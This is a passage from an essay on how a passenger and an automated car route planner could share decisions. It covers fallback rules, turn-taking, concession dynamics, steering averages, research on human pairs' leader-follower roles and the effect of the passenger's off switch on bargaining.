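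This balance is stable because neither side gains by giving way, but it ends all compromise. The two sides lose nothing on average, because every option in this example is worth a total of 8 to them. The results are more extreme, though, and someone who dislikes gambling might prefer a certain 3 to an even chance of 7 or 1. Both sides could instead agree to toss the coin between B and C, which is still worth 4 to each on average and never gives either side less than 3.

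The larger drawback is that a coin toss doesn't take into account the information each side has. It picks the planner's road half the time, whether or not the planner has data on a queue. If both sides are equally good at choosing, this is no worse than having a permanent leader, but it loses the advantage that teams without a leader had in Rothfuß's driving simulator.

A designer can encourage compromise by making the fallback worse. If the fallback is driving round the block instead of a coin toss, it is worth only 2 to each side, so both prefer B or C. But each failure to agree then leaves them with 4 in total, instead of 8 from the coin toss.

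The worse fallback is worthwhile only if it makes a better agreement possible. Suppose B were worth 6 to the person instead of 5, for a total of 9. With a coin toss as the fallback, the machine would still refuse B, because B would give it only 3. With the drive round the block as the fallback, it would have a reason to accept B. If every agreement were on B, the two sides would do better overall than with the coin toss, as long as they failed to agree in fewer than one dispute in five.

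#### Taking turns

The passenger and the planner could also take turns leading, switching at each junction. They would not need to bargain, and each would lead equally often, but someone would still have to decide who goes first.

Equal turns don't guarantee equal influence, because some junctions matter more than others. If the passenger leads where a wrong choice adds ten seconds and the planner leads where it adds ten minutes, the planner has far more influence over the journey. Over hundreds of junctions these differences may even out. Letting the two sides trade turns would help sooner, but they would have to bargain over the trades. Whoever leads at a junction can still ignore what the other side knows.

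#### Asking a third party

With a third decider, such as another passenger, a majority vote can always settle a choice between two roads. The vote can still tie when there are three roads, because each decider may want a different one.

The passenger and the planner remain equal to each other in this arrangement, but the third party settles every dispute between them. Whoever chooses the third party therefore has effective control. If the manufacturer made the third party a second planner with the same traffic data, the second planner would usually agree with the first.

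#### Dividing decisions by subject

Each side could instead have the final say on its own subject. For example, the passenger might choose the road and the planner might choose how fast the car drives. The figures in the table are invented.

| Choice | Value to the passenger | Value to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| River road | 2 | 0 |
| Main road | 0 | 4 |
| Gentle driving | 3 | 0 |
| Brisk driving | 0 | 1 |

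The passenger picks the river road because it is better for her whether the car drives briskly or gently. The planner picks brisk driving because it is better for the planner on either road. She gets 2 and the planner gets 1. With gentle driving on the main road, she would get 3 and the planner would get 4, so both would do better if each chose what the other preferred.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* states the general result that, with more than two options, no rule can both give people protected decisions of their own and always avoid outcomes that everyone likes less than some alternative. The passenger and the planner could trade concessions, but that would bring back the bargaining that dividing authority was meant to avoid.

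The designer also has to decide where one subject ends and the other begins. Choosing a lane, for example, could count as part of the route or part of the driving.

### What happens when both sides learn

Rothfuß leaves long-term learning out of his models for simplicity. But a commuter and her car may disagree at the same junction every morning, and each can learn from the results.

If both sides follow his concession formula in the four-option example and one concedes slightly later than the other, the later side gets 5 and the earlier side gets 3. Each side therefore gains by conceding a little later than its partner, whatever rate the two start with. They agree when the earlier side makes its second concession, which comes closer to the 12-second deadline as both rates fall. The table gives the time of agreement for targets that fall from 7 to 0 and for targets that fall only to 1, as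 in his 2020 study.

| Concession rate of both sides, with one conceding very slightly later | Targets fall to 0 | Targets fall to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 s | 8.0 s |
| 0.5 | 9.1 s | 9.8 s |
| 0.2 | 10.7 s | 11.1 s |
| 0.1 | 11.3 s | 11.5 s |
| 0.01 | 11.93 s | 11.95 s |

Only a very large loss from delay would stop this drift entirely. A side gets 7 if it holds out to the end against a partner who concedes everything, and 1 if it accepts its worst option at the start. It would prefer to accept that option at the start only if delay removed more than six-sevenths of the value of holding out. Otherwise, both sides end up conceding in the last fraction of a second, when reaction times settle many of the disputes and the fallback rule settles the rest.

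If the machine has to concede before the deadline, as in Rothfuß's negotiation model, only the person can keep holding out. The person learns that waiting works and gains control, even though the two formally have equal authority. If the machine can hold out past the deadline and its choice then stands, passengers may learn to yield early, which gives the machine control.

This drift is a prediction, since nobody has followed the same people and machines over months of bargaining. It is at least consistent with Rothfuß's finding that his players already conceded late, at an average rate of 0.2, in a study lasting at most 15 minutes.

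A designer could try to counteract the drift by recording past disputes and favouring the side that has won fewer of them. This would push the two sides towards equal influence, but it would also reward staged disputes. A passenger could object and lose at junctions she didn't care about, so that the rule would favour her at the junctions she did care about.

### Why steering is different

The impossibility proof doesn't apply to a steering wheel, because a wheel has positions between left and right. If a driver steers towards +1 and the machine towards −1, the average is 0, which stays the same when left and right are swapped. A rule that picks the average can therefore treat the driver and the machine equally without favouring either direction.

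The average isn't always a good choice, as the example of the pedestrian in front of the car showed. It also rewards exaggeration. If the driver steers as if she wanted +3, the average becomes +1, which is what she actually wanted. The machine can do the same in the other direction, until both are steering as hard as they can.

#### Do pairs of people keep equal roles?

When two people move an object together, they often divide the work. Reed and Peshkin (2008), in *Physical Collaboration of Human-Human and Human-Robot Teams*, had pairs move a shared device to a target. The pairs were faster than people working alone, although they considered their partners a hindrance. One partner did more of the speeding up and the other more of the slowing down. They could have arranged this only through the forces they felt.

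The partners also kept up a steady force against each other. Reed and Peshkin suggest that this may resemble the way a person tenses opposing muscles to stiffen an arm, so it isn't necessarily a sign of conflict. In this experiment, the partners took unequal roles by dividing the labour, and neither had the final say.

Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet (2012), in *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors*, explain such roles by what each partner tries to minimise. In a competition such as wrestling, each considers only their own error and effort, as both sides did in the steering game. When people row a boat together, each also considers their partner's. The researchers call this "cooperation" if somebody assigns the roles beforehand and "collaboration" if the roles develop during the task.

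Unequal roles can be stable if they reduce the total cost, because a partner who cares about that total has no reason to change them. *Evolving Dyadic Strategies for a Cooperative Physical Task* (2020) also cites evidence that human pairs prefer some difference in dominance.

The task often determines who leads. *Understanding Entrainment in Human Groups* (2024) describes ten pairs in which one person handled cubes while the other did a different part of the job. In seven pairs, the person with the cubes set the pace throughout. The other three pairs found a common rhythm without a leader. *Interacting humans use forces in specific frequencies to exchange information by touch* (2022) measured how strongly each partner's force influenced the other's in a pointing task. When partners swapped roles, the stronger influence stayed with the role. A pair could therefore have a leader at every moment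 and still share influence equally over a day by swapping roles.

Partners sometimes take equal roles, but this may not help them. AlphaGalileo's *The importance of a leader–follower relationship for performing tasks* describes a 2025 study by Takai, Fu and colleagues in which people used robot arms to keep a virtual rod horizontal. When the task was asymmetrical, the partner nearer the pivot led and pushed harder, and pairs did better than individuals. When it was symmetrical, both partners contributed about equally, but pairs did worse than individuals.

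In 2011, Noy and colleagues studied leadership with the mirror game, an exercise from improvised theatre. Two players slide handles along parallel tracks and try to make movements that are synchronised and interesting. According to *Patterns of Joint Improvisation in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, one player leads most of the time. The leader's movement is smooth, and the follower's has a slight jitter from constant corrections. But at some moments both players move smoothly and in close synchrony, with no sign of a leader. *Coordinated Interpersonal Behaviour in Collective Dance Improvisation* reports that several later studies have replicated this pattern.

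Leaderless movement is therefore possible, but it seems to come in short spells. The players also had no conflicting goals, since any movement was acceptable as long as they made it together, so the mirror game can't show what happens when one player wants to go left and the other wants to go right.

Roles also shift quickly when partners can feel each other's forces. *The role of haptic communication in dyadic collaborative object manipulation tasks* (2022) describes this as turn-taking on a very small scale, in which the partners use forces to assign the leader and follower roles.

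A robot can't easily take part in this division of roles. In *Replicating Human-Human Physical Interaction*, Reed, Patton and Peshkin (2007) replaced one partner with a robot that played one of the usual specialised roles. People believed they were working with another person, but they didn't take up the complementary role. It seems that both partners have to adjust to each other, so a robot playing a fixed role isn't enough. If so, a designer can't count on a person and a machine developing a stable division of roles just because two people would.

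### Does equality end when the two sides can't agree?

Rothfuß concludes that any two deciders, whether people, machines or one of each, stop being equal if they can't agree by a fixed deadline. The impossibility proof supports this when a fixed rule must then pick one of two roads without favouring either road, because such a rule has to favour one of the deciders.

But a coin toss keeps the two sides equal, and so does a fallback that is equally bad for both. If two friends argue about restaurants until everything has closed, both go home hungry, but neither has gained authority over the other. Rothfuß also thinks the two sides cannot count as equals if a fallback is fixed in advance, yet a designer could program a coin toss before the passenger gets into the car.

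His conclusion fits his simulator designs, which always gave one side final authority, but it is too strong as a claim about every pair of deciders.

#### The off switch

Only the passenger has an off switch, which is an objection to equal authority even if the passenger and the machine usually agree. Rothfuß replies that his definition of equality is meant for machines that are working properly. On this view, the switch is for malfunctions, not ordinary disagreements about the road.

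This works as a statement of rights, but she can press the switch for any reason. The switch's effect on the bargaining depends on what she would get by using it. The next table applies this to the four-option example, again with invented values for switching off.

| If the passenger switches the planner off | Value to her | Options she can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops on a busy road | 0.5 | None |
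| The car stops in a side street and she calls a taxi | 2 | D |
| She chooses the road herself after a short delay | 6.5 | B, C and D |

In the last row, she has no reason to accept anything but A, so the two sides are equal only formally. In the first row, the switch doesn't affect the bargaining, because even her worst option is better than using it.

A designer can therefore preserve most of the equality by having the switch bring the car to a safe stop instead of taking the passenger's preferred road. The passenger also needs the car to stop if the planner is malfunctioning. But this works only in cars without driving controls. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, lets the driver override the system at any time, so a route planner in such a car would be the driver's equal only as long as she chose not to take the wheel.
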